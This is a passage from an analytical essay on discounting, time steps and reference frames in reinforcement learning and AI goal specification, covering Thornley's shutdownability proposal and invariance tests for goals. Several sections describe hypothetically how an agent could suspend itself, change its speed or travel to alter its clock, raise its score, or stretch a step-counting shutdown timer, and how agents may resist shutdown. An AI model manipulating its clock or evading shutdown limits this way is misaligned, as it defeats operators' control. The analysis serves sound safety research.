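γ = e^(−ρΔt), or equivalently ρ = −ln γ / Δt.

*Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) uses this conversion to move between a discrete-time model and a continuous-time one. In the example above, ρ is 0.01005 per second, so the agent that takes ten steps a second needs γ = 0.998995. Both agents then give the reward 60 seconds away a weight of 0.547.

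Rewards that build up over time need converting too. Suppose an agent gets one point per step for staying upright and 100 points for reaching a door. With one-second steps, the door is worth 100 seconds of standing, but with steps a tenth as long, it is worth only 10. We should therefore multiply the reward for standing by the step length, Δt, but leave the reward for the door alone. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) found that its trained policies performed almost equally well at every step length in testing. They scored slightly higher with longer steps, but only because the reward at the end of each run was proportional to the step length.

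A common shortcut is γ = 1 − Δt/τ for some fixed time τ. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) used it with τ = 2 seconds to train a one-legged walker at 20, 10, 5 and 3 decisions per second. The shortcut is close to the exact formula only when steps are short. With this τ, a reward ten seconds away has weight 0.0063 at 20 decisions per second and 0.0042 at 3.

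Converting the discount factor can also improve training. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) trained a controller for a rotating detonation engine, in which combustion waves circle a ring-shaped chamber. Adjusting γ to keep the agent's horizon at 10 units of physical time worked better than using the same γ for every interval between actions.

### When training still depends on the step

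After the conversion, the objective is the same for every step length, but agents trained on it can still behave differently. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) explained why this happens in Q-learning in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*. For each available action, Q-learning estimates Q, the return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The shorter the step, the less each choice of action affects the return, so the gaps between the Q values shrink in proportion to the step length. If the errors in the estimates don't shrink too, they eventually determine which action looks best. In continuous time, Q is the same for all actions, so it can't guide the choice between them.

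Tallec and colleagues' alternative, Deep Advantage Updating, learns the value of the current situation separately from the advantage of each action. It divides the advantage by the step length so the gaps between actions don't vanish. They compared it with standard methods on five simulated control tasks. They ran each setting five times and kept the discount per unit of physical time the same. On two of the tasks, the step length ranged from 0.05 down to 0.002.

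The new method performed well at all step lengths on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, walking on two legs and moving a four-legged "ant". As steps became shorter, the standard method got worse at the ant task and its results on the pendulum became more erratic. On a fourth task, the results were too noisy to show any difference. On the fifth, a running "half-cheetah", even the new method's results depended on the step length.

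Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) tested another continuous-time method on four tasks, with a discount of e^(−0.8h) for a step of length h. The method had the best results in most environments, and its lead over the other methods grew as steps became shorter or noise increased.

Longer steps can also be harmful, because the agent has to commit to each action for longer. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) trained several controllers to make a decision every 32 milliseconds and then every 128. The paper's own controller performed almost as well at the slower rate, but the others got substantially worse. The paper's controller was significantly better than the others in 8 pairwise comparisons at the faster rate and 13 at the slower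 one.

Theoretical guarantees can also depend on the length of the time step. According to *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026), the main term in one recent bound on the reward lost during learning contains the fourth power of the number of steps. Halving the step length doubles the number of steps in the same task, which multiplies that factor by 16. Proofs that Q-learning converges usually rely on γ being less than 1, but converting γ to a shorter step moves it closer to 1. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) avoids this problem for systems that change smoothly apart from random noise, with error bounds that hold for every step length.

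A discount factor close to 1 also causes trouble in practice. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which is about what the conversion requires when steps become ten times shorter. All four algorithms did much worse overall, although some improved greatly on a swimming task. The study also added 100 to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Yet on the swimming task, one algorithm lost 99 per cent of its advantage over random behaviour. A change that leaves the objective invariant may therefore still affect the agent that training produces.

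### Average reward

Another option is to drop the discount and score an agent by its long-run average reward per step. As γ approaches 1, the best policy's discounted value, suitably rescaled, approaches its average reward. *EVAL* (2025) traces this link to David Blackwell's work in 1962.

Supporters of averaging point out that a discounting agent neglects whatever happens beyond about 1/(1 − γ) steps. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) gives an example that a standard algorithm solves only after careful tuning of γ. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that it is hard to work out how close γ must be to 1, because this depends on features of the environment that the agent has yet to learn.

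If all steps last equally long, the average reward per step and the average per second differ only by a constant factor, so they rank policies the same way. If step lengths vary, the two averages can rank policies differently, and we have to choose between them. Suppose one action takes one second and earns 1 point, while another takes ten seconds and earns 5. Repeating the longer action earns more per step, but repeating the shorter one earns twice as much per second.

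A finite gain or loss doesn't change this average, just as it doesn't change the Cesàro average over people, so an agent that maximizes it can put things off forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter 2006) describes an agent that can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k at a step k of its choice. If the agent lives for m steps, its best policy is to wait until step m. As m grows without limit, that policy becomes waiting forever and collecting nothing.

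Hutter asks when the average agrees with a discounted value in the long run. Let the weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … have a finite sum and never increase. The discounted value looking ahead from step k is

V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + …) / (γ_k + γ_(k+1) + …).

Hutter proved that, for bounded rewards, if the average reward over the first m steps has a limit as m grows and V_k has a limit as k grows, the two limits are equal. But one limit can exist without the other. Whether this can happen, and for which limit, depends on the horizon, defined here as the sum of the remaining weights divided by the current weight.

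| Weight of step k | Horizon at step k | If the average has a limit, must V_k? | If V_k has a limit, must the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ^k | constant | no | yes |
| 1/k² | proportional to k | yes | yes |
| 1/(k ln² k) | proportional to k ln k | yes | no |

For example, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … average 1/2, but with geometric weights and γ = 0.9, V_k alternates between 0.526 and 0.474. If the 1s and 0s come in blocks that double in length, like Pivato's 1s and −1s, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. But with the weights in the last row, V_k approaches 1/2.

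Hutter favours weights like 1/k² because they don't require anyone to choose a timescale. With these weights, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Measuring time t in minutes instead of seconds multiplies all the weights 1/t² by the same constant, so it can't change how the agent ranks its options.

The same reasoning applies to relativity, although Hutter doesn't make the connection. If we measure time from an event at the agent's home, a boost multiplies the times of all later events there by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. A boost can still change the ranking of events in different places, as it does under exponential discounting.

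### Keeping to a plan

An agent with a poorly chosen discount may keep abandoning its plans. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the weights to change as the agent gets older. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best now will still be best later. They proved that this is true exactly when, for every k, there is a constant α_k such that

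d(k, t) = α_k d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

Ageing can scale all the future weights by the same factor, but it must not change their ratios. If the ratio for two future steps did change, we could choose a reward for each step such that the agent would first prefer one and later switch to the other.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the delay t − k, the only consistent choice is geometric weights, γ^(t−k). Weights that depend on a fixed starting date, such as 1/t² or a deadline at a fixed step, are also consistent.

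An agent whose horizon moves with it makes plans that are inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent counts only the current step and the next one. It can take a reward of 1/2 now, or move on and take 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It moves on, planning to take 2/3. At the next step its horizon includes the 3/4, so it moves on again, and it never takes any reward. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 moves on twice and takes 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter also proved a limit on the agent's loss in terms of how much its weights change, so small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount, do little harm.

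### An agent that slows its clock

These results assume that the agent can't change how many steps pass before a reward. If it can, it has another way to raise its score. The application to relativity below is a new inference, not a published result about AI agents.

Suppose an agent discounts future benefits at 1 per cent per year of its own proper time, and a benefit will occur on Earth in 100 years. If the agent stays on Earth, the benefit has weight 0.368. If it flies away at 0.866 times the speed of light and returns at the same speed just as the benefit occurs, its clock advances only 50 years and the weight is 0.607. The agent would sacrifice up to 39 per cent of the benefit to make this trip, even though the trip helps nobody.

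An agent whose clock counts processing steps doesn't need a spaceship, because it can suspend itself.

| What the agent does for 100 years | Time on its clock | Weight of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs normally on Earth | 100 years | 0.368 |
| Travels at 0.866 times the speed of light and returns | 50 years | 0.607 |
| Stays on Earth, suspended half the time, and counts steps | 50 years' worth of steps | 0.607 |
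| Stays on Earth, suspended for 99 years, and counts steps | 1 year's worth of steps | 0.990 |

Observers in every frame agree on all of these numbers, so making an objective Lorentz invariant doesn't stop an agent from gaining by altering its clock. Time consistency doesn't stop this either, because the time already on the clock scales the weights of all the agent's remaining options equally, so an agent that plans the trip will still prefer to complete it once it has left.

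Proper time is harder to manipulate than a step count. Suspending the agent doesn't stop a clock in its casing, and if we ignore gravity, travel can only shorten the time that clock records between two events on Earth. An agent can raise its step count as well as lower it. If it expects a penalty in an hour, it could run faster so that more steps pass first and the penalty counts for less.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. If rewards keep arriving on Earth at a constant rate without the agent's help, the agent can double its average reward per year of its own time by continually making round trips at 0.866 times the speed of light. If it scores itself by reward per step, it can multiply its average by 100 by suspending itself 99 per cent of the time.

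The forum post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* describes a more exotic version, in which an agent discounts at 10 per cent a year from a fixed date and gives time travel a probability of 0.1 per cent. After about 70 years, the present counts for so little that the agent's best option is to look for a way back to the past. The post proposes regularly resetting the utility function so that the past no longer has extreme value. A commenter objected that the relevant probability is that the agent's own search will succeed, not that time travel is possible. The objection is weaker for suspension, which would need no new physics.

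An agent can exploit its clock only if its actions affect how many steps pass before a reward. In most training environments, its actions don't affect how long a step lasts. A trained agent also may not pursue the discounted return used in training. *About Time* (2025) studies agents that choose how long to wait before acting, with rewards discounted according to the delay. It proves that a best policy may not exist if delays can take any value. For instance, if a reward requires waiting for more than one second, the agent can always do slightly better by choosing a shorter wait that is still over one second.

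Discounting by the date on Earth would give the benefit a weight of 0.368 in every row of the table. The agent would then have no reason to travel or suspend itself, but its designer would have to justify choosing Earth's clock.

### Copies that disagree

Two copies of an agent with the same parameters and the same information can still have different preferences if their clocks run at different speeds. Suppose both use γ = 0.99 per step, but one runs at one step per second and the other at ten. Given a choice between one unit of reward in 10 seconds and two units in 60 seconds, the slow copy prefers the two units and the fast copy prefers the one. If the slow copy decides to wait but hands over control within the first 10 seconds, the fast copy will take the one unit instead. Lattimore and Hutter's argument about one agent at two ages applies here too. Whenever two copies' discount weights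 aren't proportional, the copies will rank some pair of rewards differently.

Relativity allows copies of an agent to disagree even when they run on identical hardware and sit side by side. Suppose two copies discount at 1 per cent a year of their own time and must choose between one unit of benefit now and two units on Earth in 100 years. The copy that will stay on Earth values the later option at 0.74 and prefers the benefit now, while the copy about to make the round trip values it at 1.21 and prefers to wait.

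Once the traveller is back and both copies stay on Earth, they agree about the future again if they discount exponentially. One is 100 years old and the other 50, but this age gap only scales one copy's future weights by a constant factor relative to the other's. With weights of 1/age², they would still disagree. To give up one unit in 10 years for a larger benefit in 60 years, the older copy would need at least 2.12 units and the younger one 3.36. Each copy is consistent over time, and they would agree if both counted years from a shared date on a shared clock.

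### Which clock measures a trajectory's length

Elliott Thornley's proposal for keeping AI agents under human control also depends on a unit of time. It addresses the shutdown problem of how to build capable agents that won't resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses Thornley's earlier theorem that agents satisfying six assumptions will resist or allow shutdown depending on which outcome they prefer. Many agents could expect to achieve more by continuing to run, so they would often resist.

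*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but never between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

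In Thornley's example, an agent wants only paperclips and can pay one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares the options separately for each length, and Allow is better by one paperclip in both columns. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST-agent never accepts a loss to shift probability from one length to another, and calls this Neutrality. The agent therefore allows shutdown whenever resisting brings some loss and no compensating gain at any given length.

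Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to behave like this on small grids. In one grid, an agent collects coins for 4 steps, or for 8 if it presses a button that delays shutdown. The training method reduces the reward for lengths the agent has chosen often. If there are two possible lengths and the agent has chosen the short one twice, a typical setting might multiply its next reward by 0.9 for the short length and 1.11 for the long one. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins effectively at each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to language models.

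The definitions of length differ. Thornley's 2025 paper counts timesteps, while *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier version of the proposal, refers to "different lengths of time". Thornley and colleagues also define length as time but measure it in steps. The two definitions agree on a grid where all steps are alike, but they can give different results if an agent controls its own speed. The consequences below, including those involving relativity, are new inferences.

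Suppose a factory makes 100 paperclips an hour while an agent runs, however fast the agent thinks. If we measure length in steps, running at half speed doubles the number of paperclips at every length, so a POST-agent that wants paperclips will always choose to run slowly. It still has no reason to resist a person pressing a shutdown button, because at every length it gets more paperclips by running slowly and allowing shutdown than by running slowly and giving up paperclips to resist. But if its operators have set it to stop after 3,600 steps, or use a shutdown timer that counts steps, it can stretch one hour of operation into two.

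If we measure length in hours instead, running slowly gives no extra paperclips at any length, so the agent won't give anything up to do it. But two runs almost never last exactly the same time, so we would have to group them into intervals. With intervals of a day, the agent could prefer a shutdown at 11 p.m. to one at 1 a.m., or the reverse, and might give something up to get it. With intervals of a millisecond, hardly any two runs would count as the same length, so the training method would have almost no repeated lengths to penalise.

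For agents in space, we also have to say which reference frame we measure hours in. Suppose an agent either stays on Earth, next to its shutdown button, or leaves at 0.6 times the speed of light. Either way, it shuts down after ten years in Earth's frame. If it left, it will be six light-years away by then.

| Measure of length | Stays on Earth | Leaves at 0.6 of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time in Earth's frame | 10 years | 10 years |
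| Time in the ship's frame | 12.5 years | 8 years |
| The agent's proper time | 10 years | 8 years |
| Time at the button when news of the shutdown arrives | 10 years | 16 years |

The two trajectories have the same length only by the first measure, so POST allows the agent to prefer one to the other only if length is measured that way. The first two measures depend on the choice of frame. Using the agent's proper time avoids this dependence but allows a preference that the proposal should exclude. For example, a round trip at 0.866 times the speed of light that takes 100 years as measured on Earth takes 50 years on the agent's clock, the same as a 50-year stay on Earth. A POST-agent could therefore prefer the trip and remain in operation 50 years longer by Earth's clocks.

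The last measure, how long the people at the button have to wait until they can know that the agent has stopped, is also the same for all observers, and the agent can't reduce it by travelling or suspending itself. It is less arbitrary than Earth time was for discounting, because the proposal exists to protect those people. But it only settles how lengths are compared. Thornley and colleagues suggest using a discount factor to make agents finish tasks sooner. If that factor applies per step, an agent can still gain by slowing itself down within a given length.

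## What an invariance requirement rules out in a written goal

Someone writing a goal for an AI system could try to avoid trouble with clocks by requiring the goal to be invariant. This requirement could mean at least three things.

1. The description test requires that the goal rank histories in the same way whatever coordinates we use to describe them.
2. The geometry test requires that the ranking depend only on the valued events and the geometry of spacetime. The goal may not refer to a clock, a planet or a date.
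3. The justification test lets the goal refer to such things if there is a good reason to and the agent can't alter them.

The tests themselves are new, but they have close parallels in a century-old dispute about general relativity.

### Kretschmann's objection

In November 1915, Einstein presented equations for gravity that keep the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance. He thought this property extended the principle of relativity from steady motion to accelerated motion. In 1917, Erich Kretschmann objected that general covariance doesn't restrict a theory's physical content, because with enough ingenuity we can write any theory of space and time in a generally covariant form.

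Requiring a theory to contain a particular formula excludes nothing if its symbols can be defined freely. Norton illustrates this in *General covariance, gauge theories, and the Kretschmann objection* with Newton's formula for kinetic energy, K = ½mv². If we define E as 2K and write c for the speed v, Newton's mechanics contains the formula E = mc².

A similar trick lets any goal pass the description test. Norton points out that we can treat an event's coordinates in one system as properties of the event. The Earth date of an event is then a fact on which everyone agrees. Suppose the agent who chose between benefits A and B lives on Earth, and the goal discounts by Earth date T. The traveller who passes her at a tenth of the speed of light gives B a date of t' = 96.5 years and a distance of x' = 40.1 light-years. She can recover its Earth date:

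T = γ(t' + vx') = 1.005 × (96.5 + 0.1 × 40.1) = 101 years.

She then gives B a weight of 0.364, as the agent does, and both choose A. The agent's goal is unchanged except that it now specifies which clock to use.

So the description test excludes only incomplete goals, such as "within ten years" with no clock specified. It can still catch real mistakes, such as an instruction to finish by the end of Friday that gives no time zone. Friday ends 25 hours earlier in eastern Kiribati than in American Samoa. Norton adds that once we fix a formulation, its features do express something. Similarly, when a goal names Earth's clock, readers can see that it depends on Earth and ask why it should.

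Einstein accepted Kretschmann's point but proposed preferring theories that are simple when written covariantly. A similar preference would do little to exclude arbitrary clocks from goals, since naming a clock takes only a few words.

### Allowing only geometry and the valued events

Kretschmann's objection works only if we can add variables, which the geometry test doesn't allow. Giulini's *Some remarks on the notions of general covariance and background independence* explains the difference between covariance and invariance using the diffusion equation, which can describe how ink spreads in water. The equation singles out one time coordinate. We can make it hold in all coordinates by adding a field of arrows that point along that time. It is then covariant, because it still holds if we transform the ink and the arrows together. It is invariant only under transformations for which it still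 holds when we transform the ink but not the arrows.

In flat spacetime, the relevant transformations form the Poincaré group, which has ten independent parameters: four for shifts in time and space, three for rotations and three for boosts. The diffusion equation is invariant under the shifts and rotations but not under the boosts. Discounting by date behaves the same way. If everything happens a year later, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Rotations and shifts in space don't affect dates. But a boost can reverse the ranking, as it does for A and B, so discounting by date fails the geometry test.

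A writer could try to get around the test by hiding a clock in the definition of value, such as by valuing only "diamonds finished before 2100 on Earth's calendar". Pitts (2009), in *Empirical Equivalence, Artificial Gauge Freedom and a Generalized Kretschmann Objection*, discusses the same move in physics, where theorists can disguise preferred coordinates as "clock fields" that look like ordinary contents of the world. He proposes that a theory is covariant in a substantive sense only if it doesn't need such fields. The geometry test needs a similar rule, under which an event's value may depend on its intrinsic properties, such as being a diamond or lasting an hour by its own clock, but not on its relation to an outside clock.

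Physicists have had trouble stating such a rule in general. James Anderson proposed looking for "absolute objects", structures that are the same in every solution of a theory. According to *Background Independence, Diffeomorphism Invariance, and the Meaning of Coordinates* (2015), this definition misses some structures that seem to be part of the background and includes others that don't. *On the action principle as a guide to substantive general covariance* (2025) notes that even general relativity has an absolute object under one refinement of Anderson's definition. The problem is easier for a written goal, because its author can list what has value and others can check the list for clocks.

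The geometry test greatly limits how a goal can rank histories in infinite worlds. If some transformation exchanges two histories, neither can rank above the other. Averaging can't settle every remaining comparison, because no mean on spacetime is invariant under boosts.

### Allowing a justified clock

A company that sells diamonds on Earth has good reason to set its deadlines by Earth's calendar, which its customers and creditors use, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who values diamonds for their own sake, wherever they are.

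The justification test also requires that the clock be the same whichever option the agent chooses. This rules out an atomic clock in Greenwich, which a capable agent could slow down or destroy, and the agent's own clock, since the agent can travel or suspend itself. We can instead date later events in the frame defined by the Sun's velocity on the day the operators switched the agent on. That velocity is a fact about the past, so nothing the agent does will change those dates.

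Giulini describes Anderson's suspicion of anything that, like Newton's absolute space, acts on the rest of the world without being acted on. In a goal, unlike in a physical theory, we want this one-way influence, because an agent that can change the clock used to score it can raise its score without achieving anything.

Two careful people may apply the justification test and disagree, because mathematics can't settle whether a reason is good enough. The geometry test avoids such disputes, but it rules out the company's reasonable deadline along with arbitrary ones.

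### One goal, five readings

"Make as many diamonds as possible" is a standard example in AI alignment because it seems clear. The LessWrong page *ontology identification* measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. This defines diamond but doesn't specify how to add it up over time.

Suppose an agent can make either 1,000 diamonds in 2050 that each last a year or 100 diamonds in 2060 that each last a thousand years. The first option is better if we count all the diamonds ever made, but the second is better if we count the diamonds that exist in 2100 or the total diamond-years, which are 1,000 for the first option and 100,000 for the second. The table applies the tests to these three readings and two others. The figures in brackets show how many of the ten parameters of the Poincaré group leave the ranking unchanged.

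| Reading | Description test | Geometry test | Justification test | What it leaves undecided in an infinite world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds that exist on a given date | passes if it names a clock | fails (6 of 10) | passes with a good reason for the clock and date | none of the agent's choices |
| All diamonds ever made | passes | passes (10 of 10) | passes | some choices between endless series of diamonds |
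| Diamond-years, by each diamond's own clock | passes | passes (10 of 10) | passes | the same, and some choices between single everlasting diamonds |
| Diamonds made, discounted by date | passes if it names a clock | fails (7 of 10) | passes with a good reason for the clock and rate | none of the agent's choices |
| Diamonds made in the future light cone of a named event | passes | fails (6 of 10) | passes with a good reason for the event | the same as for all diamonds ever made |

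The entries under the justification test assume that the agent can't alter the clock or event.

The two readings that depend on a date fail the geometry test, but they settle all the agent's choices. By any given date, an agent can have affected only a finite region, which holds finitely many diamonds. Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose the agent filled its future light cone with factories, so that every cubic light-year yielded one diamond a year. The number made per year would grow as the cube of time, but at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year the discounted total would be about 2.5 billion. This calculation assumes flat spacetime, but any limit on how densely factories can make diamonds gives a finite total.

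A date is not enough to determine how good whole histories are, because if space is infinite, infinitely many diamonds may exist on the same date. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that one might then have to discount for distance in space as well as in time. The agent can ignore this problem when it chooses, because the diamonds it can't affect cancel out when it compares its options.

Total diamond-years can be infinite even when the number of diamonds is finite. Suppose an agent can make one of two everlasting diamonds, one that stays at home or one that leaves at 0.6 times the speed of light. Either would give infinitely many diamond-years. In the frame halfway between them, the two would move in opposite directions at a third of the speed of light, so a half-turn swaps them. Under the geometry test, neither diamond can therefore be ranked above the other. If we count diamonds made instead,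 the options tie at one each, and no infinite sums are needed.

The light-cone reading fails the geometry test because it singles out an event, although boosts about that event leave its light cone unchanged. This hardly matters if the event is the moment the operators switch the agent on, because everything the agent can affect lies inside the cone. In a finite world, the agent then makes the same choices as if it counted all diamonds. But a badly chosen event can distort its choices. If the event happens today five light-years away, diamonds made at home count only from year 5 onwards, so the agent would rather make 90 diamonds in year 6 than 100 in year 3.

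### Carrying a goal over to a new model of time

The tests assume that the goal's author already knows relativity. But an agent might start with a simpler picture of time and correct it later. De Blanc (2011) asks in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the world model its designers used to define that goal.

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes probabilistically, and the agent receives an observation. To transfer a goal, we look for a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utility function U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

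De Blanc chooses φ together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To simulate the new model, we translate one of its states into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The error is the difference between this result and the new model's prediction. The method looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total error in both directions, including errors in predicted observations.

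He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and that first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. The best result from ten runs of the search matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. As intended, the new right-hand end got utility 1 and all other positions got 0. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new middle position a utility of about 0.5.

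De Blanc requires, among other things, that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. This is an invariance requirement, and it causes difficulty when an agent moves from Newton's concept of time to Einstein's. De Blanc's example of new physics is the change from classical to quantum mechanics, and he leaves open how to handle models with different time steps, so the argument that follows is a new inference.

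Suppose an agent with a Newtonian model has the goal of maximising the number of diamonds that exist in 2100, and then adopts a relativistic model. Each reference frame in the new model supplies a map back to Newtonian time, and different maps can give different counts. If the new model treats all frames alike, a method that uses only the models' structure must give all these maps the same score. De Blanc's search starts from random values, so two copies of the agent could end up with different maps.

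The agent's observations might single out a frame, because its sensors move with it. That frame would be the agent's own, so the goal's evaluations could change when the agent accelerated. Averaging over frames doesn't remove the dependence either, because no probability distribution over velocities weights all frames equally.

A goal of maximising the total number of diamonds ever made avoids the problem, since the total is the same in every frame. The geometry test is therefore useful even to people who see nothing wrong with naming a clock, because a goal that passes it doesn't need a new clock when the agent gives up Newtonian time.

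Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers the simpler principle that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that instead. Someone who valued warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The principle is harder to apply when one old concept covers two different things, such as the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper. Newtonian time likewise covers both how long a diamond lasts and which distant events happen on the same date. Proper time can replace it as the measure of how long the diamond lasts, but nothing in the geometry of spacetime determines which distant events share a date.

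The agent might also refuse to give up its old model. The LessWrong page describes an agent that can consider only worlds made of classical atoms. To explain quantum experiments, it concludes that it lives inside a huge classical computer that simulates quantum physics. An agent committed to universal time can keep its model more easily, by supposing that there is a true state of rest and that moving clocks run slow and moving objects shrink in just the way that hides it. No experiment would refute this, so the agent would keep discounting by a time it could never measure, and its choices would depend on its initial guess about its own velocity.

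One could instead define utility on whatever model the agent learns. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes this, but notes that the definition requires some assumptions about the environment. A single universal time could easily be one of them.

### Changes of reward that don't change behaviour

A change of coordinates redescribes the histories without changing the goal. It is important to distinguish this from changes that alter the goal's formula but not what an agent should do, because two reward functions can look different and still imply the same choices.

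Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue these changes. The simplest is to multiply all rewards by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. We assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s of the environment. If β is the discount factor per step, we then add

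βΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s'.

Suppose a robot in a diamond factory discounts with β = 0.9, and we give the states in which it carries carbon a potential of 10. It then gets 9 extra points for picking carbon up, loses 1 for each further step of carrying it, and loses 10 for putting it down. If it carries the carbon for one further step, the discounted total is

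9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0.

The extra rewards cancel however long the trip is. More generally, shaping lowers the value of every policy by the potential of the starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best.

The cancellation depends on the discount factor. If we keep the same extra rewards but change β to 0.99, the extra rewards from the trip add up to 9 − 0.99 − 9.80 = −1.79 points, which might stop the robot from carrying carbon. An engineer who changes the length of a time step, and so the discount factor, also has to recalculate the shaping rewards.

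Other changes are harmless only in a particular environment. If a machine produces two diamonds half the time and none otherwise, giving the robot one point per diamond yields the same expected reward as giving it one point per use of the machine. If the machine improves, the per-diamond reward becomes higher on average than the per-use reward.

For a discounted goal, a shift in time is equivalent to multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the best policy. A boost can reverse the choice between A and B, so it can't be equivalent to any change that preserves the best policy.

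### Bounded and local goals

Most real tasks are very different from maximising diamonds for ever. If we ask an agent to fill one warehouse by Friday, relativity changes the deadline by less than a microsecond and infinite sums never arise. We therefore have good reason not to require every goal to pass the geometry test. The warehouse goal fails the test because it refers to a place and a date, but removing them would not make anyone safer.

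Such a goal works because it is limited in space and time. Limiting its value is not enough. Suppose the utility of N diamonds is

U = 1 − e^(−N/1000),

which is 0.632 for 1,000 diamonds and can never exceed 1. If N is the number of diamonds on a given date, it still depends on the frame. If N is the number of diamonds in the whole history of an infinite universe, it may be infinite already. U is then 1 whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to make anything. We would have to count only the diamonds in some region, which makes the goal local as well.

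Local views have drawbacks as moral theories. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider several ways to escape infinite ethics, including giving little or no weight to distant strangers, and judge that each has worse drawbacks than an impartial theory that leaves some worlds unranked. But a goal for an AI agent doesn't have to be a complete theory of what is good. A diamond factory's goal can ignore distant galaxies without implying that nothing there matters. This defense doesn't work for an AI system that is meant to pursue the good of everyone, everywhere.

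### Reasoning as if only the affected part existed

Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that even impartial agents can usually ignore the infinite part of the universe. They extend the method of adding up differences to uncertain outcomes by comparing probabilities. For each place l and each possible value v, take the probability that v occurs at l under option 1, subtract its probability under option 2, and multiply by v. Option 1 is better if

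Σ v × [P₁(v at l) − P₂(v at l)] > 0

in every order of addition.

This works in many cases where comparing outcomes doesn't. For example, our choices might affect which Boltzmann brains form in the far future, so the outcomes of almost any two options could differ in infinitely many places. But we can't predict these effects. Each possible brain is equally probable whichever option we choose, so all these terms are zero.

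The rule also ranks the treatments in the endless clinic, whose outcomes cannot be compared if we ignore position. The better treatment raises each patient's chance of recovery by 0.8, and these gains add up to infinity in any order. The rule passes the geometry test because it uses neither order nor dates.

Its limits appear when an option has predictable effects in infinitely many places. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention that our descendants might create new universes or perform infinitely many computations. Suppose the people in an endless population will have welfare levels of either 2, 6, 2, 6, … or 3, 4, 3, 4, …, and we can make the first pattern one percentage point more likely. Each person's expected welfare then changes, by −0.01, +0.02, −0.01, +0.02, …, and the total change depends on the order in which we add these numbers. Tarsney and Wilkinson see no clear answer in such cases and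 think the options may be incomparable.

Tarsney and Wilkinson expect these cases to arise mainly in choices that affect humanity's long-term survival or values, not in everyday choices such as what to have for breakfast. An AI agent whose goal is to make as many diamonds as possible would face them much more often, because it would look for ways to keep making diamonds forever. Tarsney and Wilkinson also hold that theories of this kind should prioritise any chance of an infinite improvement over any finite improvement. A diamond maximiser that followed such a theory would give up a trillion certain diamonds for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless supply.

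One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider its drawbacks too serious, but a designer may accept it as a safety limit. So finite-effects reasoning works well for agents with modest tasks, but poorly for agents with the open-ended goals that make frame dependence matter.

### Models trained without a formula

Developers train current language models on human text, examples of good answers, ratings and written principles, rather than writing down a utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a language model gets its values mostly from the people who wrote its training texts, and that no single utility function could capture all of those values. It also argues that a rigid goal such as making paperclips couldn't determine every decision of an agent intelligent enough to cope with a complex world. If this is right, the diamond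 table doesn't describe the values of any current model.

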